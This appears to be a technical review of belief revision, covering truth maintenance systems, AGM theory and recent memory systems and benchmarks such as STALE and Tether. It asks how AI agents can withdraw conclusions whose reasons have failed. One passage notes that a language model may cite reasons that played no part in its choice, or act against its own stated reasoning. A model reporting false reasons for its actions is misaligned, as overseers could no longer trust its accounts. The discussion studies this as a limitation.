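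Dewar offers some cases as indirect evidence. In late 2000 his team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to depend on continued economic growth. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and one began before the company had finished doing so. Dewar reports that a typical application uncovers one or two hidden assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. He developed the method himself and doesn't count the assumptions it missed, so we can't tell from his figures what share of them it finds.

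Critics can fairly object that the most dangerous assumptions are the ones planners do not know they hold. The Army project offers some support for this. The RAND team published a sample of the 23 assumptions and judged that only the unstated ones in it were arguably important. Success can make the problem worse, because people stop questioning whatever has worked. RAND's summary of the 2002 book attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

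Dewar accepts that no planner can list every assumption, but thinks outsiders can find much of what insiders miss. He suggests showing them the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. A newcomer may then add one that had seemed too obvious to mention. A new plan also requires a new search for assumptions, because it creates new dependencies. For example, a company that responds to a rival by building an unusual factory may become dependent on interest rates for the first time.

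With *M* ways for assumptions to fail, there are 2^*M* − 1 possible combinations, or 15 for only four, so Dewar and colleagues recommend examining each failure separately unless a particular combination clearly deserves attention. This keeps the work manageable, but it can miss small changes that add up. Suppose A raises its price by $6 a valve and B cuts its price by $5. Either change alone would leave A the better buy, but together they bring A's cost to $126 and B's to $125 without meeting any of the recorded conditions for revisiting the decision.

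Their other answer to the objection is that planners keep the assumptions they have found and add to them in each planning cycle, so missing one the first time matters less. This is reasonable for the Thames, where the agency looks again every five years and the plan runs to the end of the century. A single order of valves is over in ten days, too soon for a second planning cycle. But a factory that places 100 such orders a year could add the port to its list of assumptions after the first strike, provided somebody works out why the valves were late and the agent reads the list before it places the next order.

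## Truth maintenance systems and the theory of belief revision

RAND's analysts had to recover the Army's assumptions from finished documents, because few people had written them down. A truth maintenance system (TMS) is the part of a reasoning program that records the reason for each conclusion as the program draws it. When a reason fails, the system can find every conclusion that depended on it. Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, published an influential design in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the modern study of belief revision to two traditions that converged in the mid-1980s. One was computer scientists' work on updating databases, including Doyle's system, and the other was philosophers' work on how a rational person changes their mind.

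### Doyle's nodes and justifications

Doyle's design has two parts, a problem solver and a TMS. The problem solver contains the subject knowledge, such as facts about valves and suppliers, and draws conclusions. The TMS, which contains no subject knowledge, keeps a node for each statement the problem solver might believe, stores the reasons for it, and works out which nodes currently have good support. Those nodes are "in", and the rest are "out". "Out" means only that the system has no valid reason to believe the statement, which may still be true.

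Each reason, or justification, consists of an IN-list and an OUT-list. A justification is valid if every node on its IN-list is in and every node on its OUT-list is out, as de Kleer (1986) summarises the rule in *An Assumption-based TMS*. One valid justification is enough to bring a node in.

The OUT-list already encodes "believe this unless that is believed", which is the form a revision condition takes. The table shows how an agent could store its reasons for ordering valves from supplier A. Three other nodes stay out throughout: Moved (A has moved its delivery date past the 10th), Cheap B (B's price is below $90) and Renewed (A has renewed its certificate).

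| Node | Statement | IN-list | OUT-list | 1st | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapsed | A's certificate has lapsed | No justification until the 4th | | out | in |
| Valid | A's certificate is valid | The register lists A | Lapsed | in | out |
| On time | A will deliver by the 10th | A has confirmed the date | Moved | in | in |
| Testing | The factory has to test A's valves | Empty | Valid | out | in |
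| Checked | Someone will have checked A's valves before use | Valid; or, separately, Testing | Empty | in | in |
| Cost | A's valves cost $120 each in total | Valid, On time | Empty | in | out |
| Choice | A is the better buy | Cost | Cheap B | in | out |

Lapsed, Moved and Cheap B are the three revision conditions in the agent's original record. On the 4th, the problem solver learns that the certificate has lapsed, and the system relabels the nodes.

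1. The problem solver gives Lapsed a justification with an empty IN-list and only Renewed on its OUT-list. Renewed is out, so Lapsed comes in.
2. The system follows the links forward from Lapsed and erases the labels of the nodes that might change: Valid, Testing, Checked, Cost and Choice. It leaves On time alone, because that node does not depend on the certificate.
3. The only justification for Valid has Lapsed on its OUT-list, so Valid goes out.
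4. Testing has only Valid on its OUT-list, so Testing comes in.
5. Checked loses its first justification, but its second is now valid because Testing is in. Checked therefore stays in.
6. Cost needs Valid, so it goes out, and Choice goes out with it.

The system has withdrawn the reason for choosing A, but it has not chosen B. The problem solver still has to work out that A now costs $135 a valve and B costs $130. It also has to cancel the order by the 7th, because A has already received it and relabelling a node has no effect on it. The system does not monitor the certificate register either, so if the problem solver never reads about the lapse, every node keeps its old label.

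The system keeps the failed justifications, so nobody has to repeat the original comparison if A renews its certificate on the 6th. The problem solver can bring Renewed in, which sends Lapsed out and brings Valid, Cost and Choice back in.

Doyle's system also rejects circular support. Suppose a later session records "A is dependable" because the factory chose A, and "the factory was right to choose A" because A is dependable. Neither statement has support from outside the loop, so both stay out. A loop through an OUT-list can make a consistent labelling impossible. If a node's only justification has that same node on its OUT-list, the justification is valid only while the node is out, but a valid justification would make the node in.

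### Tracing a contradiction to its source

Sometimes the problem solver learns that a conclusion is wrong without learning why. Suppose that on the 3rd, before any news about the certificate, the finance department reports that A's valves will cost $135 each in total, which contradicts Cost. The system traces Cost back to Valid and On time, each of which is in only while some other node is out. One of them must be wrong, but the report does not show which.

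The system picks a culprit. If it picks Valid, it gives Lapsed a new justification whose IN-list contains the register entry and On time. This amounts to inferring that, since A will deliver on time, the extra $15 must come from testing. Researchers call this dependency-directed backtracking because the program goes back to a choice that contributed to the contradiction instead of automatically undoing its latest choice.

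De Kleer uses a puzzle about three variables, each of which can be 0 or 1, to show why this saves work. Every value requires a slow calculation. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations, while undoing the latest choice after each failure takes 14. Eight of those 14 repeat earlier work, and a program can avoid repeating it by storing its results and the combinations of values that caused each failure.

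But finding the beliefs that might be wrong is easier than choosing which to give up. Doyle and Wellman complained in 1990 that reason maintenance, another name for truth maintenance, chose its revisions arbitrarily. In the valve case, A may be late and its certificate may still be valid. An agent that recorded a lapsed certificate on this evidence would be making up a fact. It could instead have asked the finance department what the $15 was for.

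### De Kleer's alternative: every set of assumptions at once

Doyle's system keeps one consistent set of beliefs at a time. This was awkward for Johan de Kleer, who worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. His program assumed that each component worked and predicted the measurements that should follow. When a measurement differed from the prediction, he wanted to compare several contradictory explanations side by side.

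In his assumption-based system, an environment is a set of assumptions, and a node's label lists the smallest environments from which the node follows. An environment that leads to a contradiction is called a nogood, and the system removes it and every environment containing it from all labels.

The valve order involves four assumptions. Let C stand for "A's certificate is valid", D for "A delivers by the 10th", B100 for "B charges $100" and B110 for "B charges $110". B cannot charge both prices, so {B100, B110} is a nogood. B's total cost is its price plus $30, and A's is $120 plus $15 for each of C and D that is false.

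| Node | Label |
|---|---|
| A costs $120 | {C, D} |
| A costs at most $135 | {C}, {D} |
| B costs at least $130 | {B100}, {B110} |
| B costs $140 | {B110} |
| A is the better buy | {C, D, B100}, {C, B110}, {D, B110} |

The last label comes from two justifications. A is the better buy if A costs $120 and B at least $130, or if A costs at most $135 and B costs $140. To compute the label, the system takes one environment from each node in a justification and combines them. The first justification gives {C, D, B100} and {C, D, B110}, and the second gives {C, B110} and {D, B110}. The system then drops {C, D, B110}, because the smaller set {C, B110} is enough.

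When the certificate lapses, {C} becomes a nogood, which leaves only {D, B110} in the label for "A is the better buy". A is now the right choice only if it delivers on time and B has raised its price to $110, so the agent can see from the label which two facts to look up before it cancels. Doyle's version withdrew the choice without that guidance, though an agent could have added a second justification for it.

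The computational burden comes from the number of combinations. With *n* assumptions there are 2^*n* environments, so four assumptions give 16 and 20 give 1,048,576. Labels list only the smallest environments, which usually keeps them short, but in the worst case a single label over 20 assumptions could hold 184,756 of them. De Kleer says his system is practical even with 1,000 assumptions. In his experience, most contradictions show up in small sets, and a problem that forces the system through every combination takes some ingenuity to construct. The system can easily handle a purchase with four assumptions, even in the worst case.

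Changing facts are harder to handle in the valve order. Once the system has recorded {C} as a nogood, if the certificate were renewed on the 6th, it would have to remove the nogood, restore any more specific nogoods that {C} had replaced, and possibly recompute every label. De Kleer advises against such removals. He recommends adding a separate assumption to each justification that might need to be retracted, so that the problem solver can later contradict that assumption. This makes a reason easy to withdraw but not to restore, so an agent would do better to use separate assumptions for "valid on the 4th" and "valid on the 6th".

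### The AGM theory of belief change

Whereas Doyle and de Kleer built programs, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions in 1985 that any rational change of belief should meet, whatever program carries it out. Their theory is known as AGM, after their initials. Alchourrón and Makinson had been studying how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had been studying "if" sentences.

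In AGM, a belief set *K* contains everything that follows logically from its members. No person or computer could list all of these consequences. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore suggested reading *K* as what someone is committed to believing. Three operations change the set:

- Expansion, written K + p, adds the statement p and everything that follows from it, and removes nothing.
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, gives up p without adopting its opposite.
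- Revision, written K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever is needed to keep the beliefs consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where ¬p means "not p". To accept that A's certificate has lapsed, the agent first stops believing that it is valid and then adds the belief that it has lapsed.

The first step can require the agent to choose which beliefs to give up. Suppose it believes that the register lists A and that the register lists only valid certificates. Together these imply that A's certificate is valid, so to give up that conclusion, the agent has to give up at least one of them. In AGM, the agent considers every maximal subset of *K* that doesn't imply the unwanted belief, selects the best of these subsets, and keeps the beliefs that all the selected subsets share.

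Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by entrenchment, meaning how useful each one is for inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. He thought that laws of nature should usually outrank single observations because they explain more. In the register example, the observation would probably outrank the generalization, since the agent has seen A's entry and was only presuming that the register is always right. AGM specifies how to use such a ranking, but the agent has to supply it.

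The basic postulates are easier to compare side by side.

| Postulate | Contraction by p | Revision by p |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own logical consequences | The same |
| Success | p is gone, unless it is a truth of logic | p is in the result |
| Inclusion | Nothing new comes in | Nothing comes in that simply adding p would not bring |
| Vacuity | If p was not believed, nothing changes | If p conflicts with nothing, the agent simply adds it |
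| Extensionality | Logically equivalent statements have the same effect | The same |
| Recovery | Adding p back restores everything that was lost | No counterpart |
| Consistency | No counterpart | The result is consistent if p is |

Recovery, the most disputed postulate, expresses the idea of minimal change, that an agent should give up no more beliefs than it must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then points out that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would have to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for this was the novel.

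The success postulate is also questionable. An agent that follows it must believe a forged email saying that A's certificate has lapsed, however unlikely the claim is. Logicians have since developed versions of the theory in which the agent first decides whether new information is credible.

The revision postulates are also weaker than the phrase "minimal change" suggests. Whenever new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, they allow the agent to discard all its previous beliefs and keep only the new information and its consequences. Such an agent would forget B's price and the factory's deadline when it learned about the certificate. Later work added requirements to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

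The theory also covers conditional statements like "If A's certificate lapsed, I would buy from B". Under the Ramsey test, an agent believes "if p, then q" exactly when it would believe q after revising its beliefs by p. Faithfulness, as the term is used for revision conditions, closely resembles this test but has a choice in place of the belief q. Gärdenfors proved that an agent cannot store all such conditional statements among its ordinary beliefs and also satisfy a set of plausible revision postulates.

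Suppose a hotel guest believes that the man next door is totally deaf, and then gives up that belief. The guest now has reason to accept "If I practise the trumpet tonight, I will keep him awake." Giving up one belief has added another, which the Inclusion postulate forbids. Levi accepted the Ramsey test but kept such conditionals out of the belief set. For an AI agent, this suggests treating a revision condition as a description of the agent on the day it wrote the condition. Anything the agent learns later could make that description inaccurate, even news about a different supplier.

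### Keeping beliefs for their reasons or for their fit

*Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) contrasts the foundations and coherence approaches. In the foundations approach, which truth maintenance exemplifies, an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. In the coherence approach, which AGM exemplifies, an agent keeps a belief as long as it fits logically with the others, wherever it came from.

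The two approaches can give different results in the valve order. Suppose A's certificate lapses while the agent has no current price for B. The belief "A is the better buy" has lost its original support, so a foundations agent withdraws it. The lapse does not contradict the belief, since B may have raised its price to $110, so a coherence agent can keep it.

Gärdenfors defended coherence in *The dynamics of belief systems* (2011, first published in 1990). He pointed out that people seldom remember where their beliefs came from, and that in experiments they often kept a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invented. He also argued that storing and tracing every reason takes memory and time, and that an entrenchment ranking can recover much of the information those reasons would have provided.

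Doyle replied that this last argument undermines the economic one, because a ranking that holds enough information to recover the reasons takes at least as much work to keep up to date as the reasons themselves. He also denied that only coherence theorists can be conservative, because a system that records reasons can choose revisions that change few beliefs too. The psychological argument has little force for designing an agent. Even if people keep beliefs after the evidence for them is gone, an agent should avoid doing so when money depends on the result.

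*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. The practical question is therefore what to store. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes she will vote for it if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it, but Bob now expects her to vote against it. No one could have predicted this difference from a list of the beliefs they shared. Likewise, a record that holds only an agent's choice and the current facts does not show which facts the choice depends on.

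Storing reasons can cause false alarms, because a decision can lose its recorded reason and still be right. Doyle and Wellman proposed that an agent should revise part of a plan only if the expected benefit of finding and changing it exceeds that of carrying on. Suppose a review of the valve order costs $300 in staff time. If the certificate lapses while B charges $100, switching saves $5 on each of 200 valves, or $1,000. If B cuts its price to $89, switching saves only $200. The original record would reopen the order in both cases, but the savings would exceed the cost of the review only in the first.

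### Revising after a mistake and updating after a change

An agent can learn that a belief was wrong all along, or that it was right but the world has since changed. Logicians usually call the change in belief "revision" in the first case and "updating" in the second. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon formalized the distinction in the early 1990s.

Suppose someone knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If a witness reports that the item is a book, it follows that there is no magazine. If the witness instead reports that someone has just put a book on the table, there may now be both. Both reports imply that "there is a book on the table", but they support different conclusions about the magazine.

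Formally, the person starts with two possible situations, "book only" and "magazine only". Revision keeps the situations that fit the news, which leaves "book only". Updating changes each situation as little as possible to make the news true. "Book only" stays the same and "magazine only" becomes "book and magazine", so both results remain possible.

In the valve example, A now costs $135 a valve whether its certificate expired in the previous month or on the 4th, but the expiry date affects whether the agent should doubt its other orders. If the certificate expired in the previous month, the register was already wrong when the agent consulted it on the 1st, and the agent should recheck everything else it took from there. If the certificate expired on the 4th, the register was right on the 1st and the agent has no new reason to distrust it.

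Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each statement. An agent that records "A's certificate was valid on the 1st, according to the register" can keep this entry if the certificate lapses on the 4th, and correct it if the register turns out to have been wrong. If the entry were undated ("A's certificate is valid"), the agent would have to delete it in either case, and could not tell afterwards whether its original decision had been a mistake.

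### Defeaters and the endless list of exceptions

In *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies object that AGM considers only beliefs and their logical relations. They argue that a proper account must also consider the arguments behind beliefs, including arguments that are good until something defeats them. Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, without being evidence for the opposite. If a wall looks red and someone then notices a red lamp shining on it, the wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so.

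Suppose the agent believes that A's certificate is valid because the register lists it. A letter from the certifying body withdrawing the certificate is a rebutting defeater, and the agent should then treat the valves as uncertified and compare prices again. A notice that the register has not been updated since spring is an undercutting defeater. In that case the agent should check the certificate through another source, and the order can stand if A can produce a current one.

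Both kinds fit on an OUT-list, but an agent that looks only for events that would make A the wrong choice will tend to miss the undercutting kind. If the register is outdated, the agent can no longer tell what A's valves cost, even if their price has not changed. That may also be a reason to reopen the order while cancelling is free.

Someone can always think of another exception to add to the OUT-list. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem and illustrated it in a 1980 paper with a rule for crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Each added requirement makes the rule harder to apply, and readers can still name one that is missing. The port in the valve order raises the same difficulty.

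McCarthy responded with a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that nothing abnormal will interfere unless what it knows implies otherwise. In Doyle's notation, On time could have a single general node on its OUT-list, "something prevents A from delivering by the 10th". The problem solver can later add a strike, a flood or a cancelled ferry as a justification for that node without editing the record of the original decision. This keeps the record short and allows for exceptions that nobody foresaw.

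It does not find the exceptions, though. The general node stays out until the problem solver connects the dockers' notice with A's delivery. A program with fixed rules will make that connection only if someone has given it a rule about ports, but a language model may well make it without one if it reads the notice alongside the order. An agent could therefore record specific conditions for a simple program to check, and a general condition for a language model to check against the news.

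### What a language-model agent lacks

A truth maintenance system (TMS) requires the problem solver to report every inference with its reasons. A language model does not produce a list of these as it works. It can write one when asked, but the list is also generated text and may leave out whatever decided the choice. Suppose a model chose supplier A because A came first in the list of suppliers, but cited A's certificates as the reason. A TMS would maintain the justification about certificates, even though they played no part in the choice, because it can guarantee only that its labels follow from the justifications it receives.

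A TMS also needs to recognise when two statements are the same. De Kleer warns that many of his system's advantages disappear if a program creates a new node each time it derives the same statement. In an agent's notes, "A's certificate is valid", "supplier A is certified" and "no testing needed for A" may express one dependency in three ways. Recent systems divide the work between a language model and a symbolic program. In *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model translates each remark in a conversation, and the program then traces what depends on it. The symbolic program's guarantee does not cover the translation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, avoid part of the problem by testing on memories whose dependencies are already annotated.

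AGM makes the stronger assumptions that an agent's beliefs are consistent and include all their logical consequences, and that the same beliefs and the same new information always lead to the same result. A language model may accept each step of an argument but not its conclusion, or answer differently when someone rewords the question. It can write on one page of its notes that supplier A is certified and on another that the certificate has lapsed, and nothing forces it to reconcile them. It is hard to tell which of the two it "believes" except by watching which supplier it orders from.

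In Doyle's system, withdrawing a reason automatically withdraws every conclusion that has no other support. When a language model reads "A's certificate has lapsed" beneath "Ordered from A, because A is certified", nothing forces it to withdraw the decision. It may cancel the order, or it may explain correctly why the order no longer makes sense and then pay the invoice. To get Doyle's guarantee, a developer has to put the check outside the model, such as in an ordering system that could refuse the payment until someone has reviewed the decision.

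## The STALE benchmark and memory systems that track dependencies

Doyle's system could withdraw a conclusion because it stored each conclusion with its reason. Most AI agents with long-term memory store separate notes without this link. When a question arrives, a search program retrieves the notes closest to it in wording or meaning, and the language model answers from those. An old conclusion can therefore stay in memory, unflagged, after the reason for it no longer holds. For example, if a testing laboratory loses its licence, the notice will not mention supplier A's valves, so a search for "supplier A" may not find it.

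STALE, a benchmark from May 2026, tests whether assistants notice such changes. In its standard example, a user tells an assistant that they enjoy biking to work every day. Months later, the user asks how to recover from a leg they broke playing basketball. The second message does not mention cycling, but it should change the assistant's answer to the next question about commuting.

### What STALE asks

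*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict. It occurs when a new message, combined with common knowledge, makes an earlier belief false, but no message says so outright, as "I no longer cycle" would. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new message changes one attribute and that change affects another, as the broken leg affects the commute.

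The benchmark has 400 scenarios. A language model wrote each pair of messages, another model screened them, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. Chao and colleagues then placed each pair in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked three questions about the pair, for a total of 1,200 questions.

| Probe | Question in the cycling example | What a good answer does |
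|---|---|---|
| State resolution | Does the user still commute by cycling? | Recognises that the injury has overtaken the old belief |
| Premise resistance | Since the user rides every day, can you write a bike maintenance plan? | Rejects the premise |
| Implicit policy adaptation | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | Suggests travel that suits a broken leg, unprompted |

Some of the expected inferences in STALE are debatable. In one propagated conflict, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected inference is that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday, so a careful assistant might prefer to ask whether they have moved.

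Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best among the language models tested without a separate memory system, scoring 55.2 percent overall. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems tested. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems that run on the small model GPT-4o-mini, and CUPMem is Chao and colleagues' own prototype.

| System | Direct: state | Direct: premise | Direct: adaptation | Propagated: state | Propagated: premise | Propagated: adaptation | Overall |
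|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini usually identified an outdated belief when asked about it directly, but in most cases it accepted the same belief when the user took it for granted. This matters for agents that act on instructions, because instructions often contain assumptions. For example, a manager who writes "pay the invoice for the certified valves" assumes that the valves are still certified.

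When the model failed, it often had the new information. LightMem retrieved the newer message for 67.8 percent of the adaptation questions but answered 78.6 percent of those questions incorrectly. The problem began when the message first arrived. At that point, LightMem had the outdated memory among its top three matches in 60.5 percent of cases, but it classified only 3.3 percent of those memories as needing an update.

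Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of leaving an old fact next to its replacement. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. When the old fact was absent, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When it took the place of an unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 percent for the larger Qwen3-14B. Some of this drop may have come from the models relying on general knowledge, since the "old" facts were often true in the real world and the replacements were invented.

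Direct replacements can be handled simply by keeping only the latest value of each fact. In a similar test in *TEPA* (2026), a memory that did this scored 0.890, as did a more elaborate system that revoked old entries. Without revocation, the elaborate system scored 0.630. Keeping the latest value would not correct the cyclist's outdated commute, though, because the broken leg is not a new value for "commute".

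CUPMem handles both kinds of conflict when a message arrives. A language model reviews the older memories that the message might affect, including those in related areas of life, and keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks it as unknown. Later answers can use only the memories that are still active. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent, with the largest gains in recognising outdated beliefs and rejecting false premises. CUPMem was still well behind Gemini on adaptation, so avoiding an outdated fact did not ensure that it planned around the new one.

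STALE has one large gap as a test of revision. It does not measure false alarms, because every question concerns an outdated belief.

### Scores since the launch

Stronger models have come out since May, but *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a paper from September, still cited 55.2 percent as the best model's score. The highest later figure is 88.8 percent, which covers only the propagated conflicts. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported it in *TRACE*, where they recast each scenario as the return of an agent to a team that had changed things in its absence. Gemini 3 Flash reached that score with their own method and scored 70.3 percent with the best existing method they tried.

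Most of that rise probably comes from the new set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46 percent on propagated conflicts in the original test, and there is no obvious reason for a lighter model from the same family to do so much better. CUPMem's scores vary just as widely depending on who tests it, from 51.7 percent in one later paper to 80.6 percent on a subset of propagated conflicts in another.

There is some evidence that the problem persists in newer models. Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a company's account of a related benchmark called Memora, calls current systems' results "humbling" and reports spot checks on models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

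### Tether: links written with the conclusion

CUPMem has to infer which memories a new message might affect. A system could instead record what each conclusion depends on when it stores the conclusion. Each recorded dependency is a basic revision condition, because the conclusion should be reconsidered if the dependency no longer holds.

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system called Tether. It is based on the observation that an agent has its reasons in view when it reaches a conclusion, but by the time one of those reasons fails, the conclusion may be hundreds of messages back. Their agent publishes software libraries and remembers which ones have passed a check so that it doesn't have to check them again.

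1. After each session, a language model reads the transcript and writes short records. When it records that a library has passed, it also lists the exact versions of the components on which that verdict rests.
2. Before the agent reads its memory, an ordinary program follows these links through the entire store. It withdraws a passing verdict if anything underneath has failed or become unsettled, or if the store mentions a newer version of it.
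3. The agent sees the withdrawn verdict as unsettled, without an explanation, and has to run the check again.

In one simulated history, a user pastes a parts list into the first session. It shows that the library grouse v2 uses a model signed with the key onyx v4, and everything passes. In session 23 the user mentions in passing that someone has revoked the key. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. An agent with an ordinary memory of facts relied on a record that had been true when written, and published the library. An agent with Tether checked again and did not publish it.

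Across 1,364 such cases, in which an object failed because of something it depended on, the agent with ordinary memory published 62 percent of the failing objects and the agent with Tether published 0.3 percent. Tether needed 37 percent fewer checks than repeating every check. Discarding all earlier verdicts after any failure was just as safe but took 32 percent more checks than Tether. In most cases the retrieved records contained nothing about the failed component, so a model that read them better would not have solved the problem. Even when they did contain something, the agent with ordinary memory published 199 of the 318 failing objects that it decided on without a check.

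Tether also withdrew 9.6 percent of the verdicts that were still valid. All of these false alarms came from the rule about newer versions. A link records that a component matters, but not which changes to it would matter. In the valve purchase, a bare link to supplier B's price would reopen the order after any price change, however small, while the condition "B's price falls below $90" would reopen it only if the price fell below that threshold. In Tether, a false alarm leads to an extra check every time the agent relies on the verdict while the newer version is on record, so false alarms add little work only if each check takes little work.

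The 0.3 percent figure depends on users stating each dependency in the same message that asks for the check. Wang and colleagues also tested histories in which the dependencies came up in a separate session. The share of failing objects that the agent published rose to 9.4 percent when that session came before the check and 22.1 percent when it came after. The errors came mostly from missing links rather than from the program that follows the links. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects where a link was missing, and 1 of 370 where the recorded chain was complete.

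The model that writes the records also matters. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a weaker model, the agent published 30 percent of the failing objects even in the favourable arrangement. *StaleBench* (2026) found a similar dependence in Mem0, a popular memory system, which retrieved self-contradictory information for 65 percent of queries when a smaller model maintained the memory and for 3 percent when a larger one did.

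### PACMI and Grounded Continuation: what supplied links can show

PACMI has the same lead author as Tether, but in its tests human annotators supply the links. Suppose an agent has noted that a hotel has rooms on 10 January, concluded from this that the hotel suits the trip, and decided to book it. It then learns that the hotel is sold out. A language model compares this news with each stored memory and finds that it replaces the first note, so PACMI marks that note as superseded. A program then follows the links from the note and marks the conclusion as needing verification and the decision as historical only. A similar note about another hotel stays active.

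PACMI keeps the text of everything it marks, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. Another method, which rewrote old memories in place, answered only 42 percent of such questions correctly.

PACMI answered 99 percent of 300 questions correctly, against 90 percent for the best alternative. Little of that lead is clearly due to the links. When Wang and colleagues stopped the program from following them, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories and the program could show the model five entries, so the relevant news was usually included even without the links. Removing a separate step, which checks whether the question rests on an outdated assumption, cut accuracy to 83 percent. Wang and colleagues also report that PACMI found every affected memory and withdrew no valid ones, but they point out that this only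 confirms that the program follows the links correctly.

Grounded Continuation applies the same idea to conversations. A language model labels each remark with one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, supporting or revising. A program uses these labels to update a map of what each claim depends on. In one of the scripted conversations, a team picks a design for a shared editor based on three assumptions, including an unconfirmed one about long documents. If that assumption turns out to be wrong, the program should flag the design choice but not a separate decision about access rights.

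He and colleagues report results with and without supplied links between steps. Given the correct links, the program found exactly the right set of affected steps in all 64 test scenarios, while looking only one link ahead gave the right set in 13. GPT-4o, an older model, also got all 64 right when it read just the relevant chain, and 61 when it read the whole 51,000-token structure. Following links that are already written down is therefore not the hard part for either a program or a model.

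They then had GPT-4o build the map from raw text. This changed accuracy by less than 2.3 percentage points on logic puzzles with a series of stated edits. Long, open-ended conversations were harder. When a premise had been revised, the system scored 0.249 and ordinary retrieval scored 0.202, so the map helped in the cases it was meant for, though both scores are low. When every premise still held, the system scored 0.347 and ordinary retrieval scored 0.353.

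### TRACE and StateGraph: links found afterwards

TRACE acts when an agent returns to a shared task after an absence, and it does not need links from the time of the decision. First it combines a snapshot taken when the agent left with a log of what has changed since, and removes memories that a logged change explicitly replaces. A language model then scans the log for events that might undermine one of the remaining memories, and a second step judges each suspected pair of event and memory. TRACE also checks that the agent has permission to use each memory that is left and that the memory suits the task. If the remaining memories do not cover the agent's open duties, TRACE starts the agent afresh or blocks its return.

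Xiong and colleagues measured both kinds of error on a set of team discussions. TRACE kept 92.6 to 98.3 percent of the valid information, depending on the model, and rejected 98.4 to 99.5 percent of the invalid information. On STALE's propagated conflicts, it scored 52.3 percent with a Qwen model and 54.4 percent with a DeepSeek model, compared with 30.0 and 26.9 percent for the best existing methods. CUPMem did better than TRACE on a subset but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's score on that subset fell from 73.3 percent for the shortest absences to 43.3 percent for the longest, which suggests that it loses accuracy by leaving the search for dependencies until the agent returns.

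*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), which again involves Tether's lead author, provides the most direct evidence on whether a model can recover links from history. It describes StateGraph, which proposes possible links and then tests each by asking whether the second statement would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. A plan for a 3 p.m. meeting depends on the user's Friday afternoon being free, so that link passes. Two facts about the same meeting may fail the test because neither depends on the other.

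StateGraph proposed only 62.5 percent of the true links in 50 cases that its designers wrote. Its final set of links scored 61.7 percent on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and spurious links. Removing the counterfactual question raised the rate of wrongly withdrawn memories from 5.2 to 19.0 percent. The same language model proposes and judges the links, so it can make the same mistake in both steps.

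The systems ran on different tests, so the table cannot rank them.

| System | Who supplies the links | Stale items missed | Valid items wrongly withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | Annotators | None | None |
| Grounded Continuation, 64 scenarios | The benchmark | None | None |
| Tether | A model, when it records the conclusion | 0.3%, or 9.4–22.1% if the links come up separately | 9.6% |
| StateGraph | A model, from the history | 10.8% | 5.2% |
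| TRACE, team discussions | A model, when the agent returns | 0.5–1.6% | 1.7–7.4% |

The rows with perfect scores are the ones where the links were supplied, so they aren't evidence that an agent could find the links itself. Tether's results favour recording links when a decision is made, which is also when an agent would write a revision condition. But Tether's dependencies are easy to identify because a user states them in a parts list, while the purchasing agent is given no list showing that its valves depend on a port.

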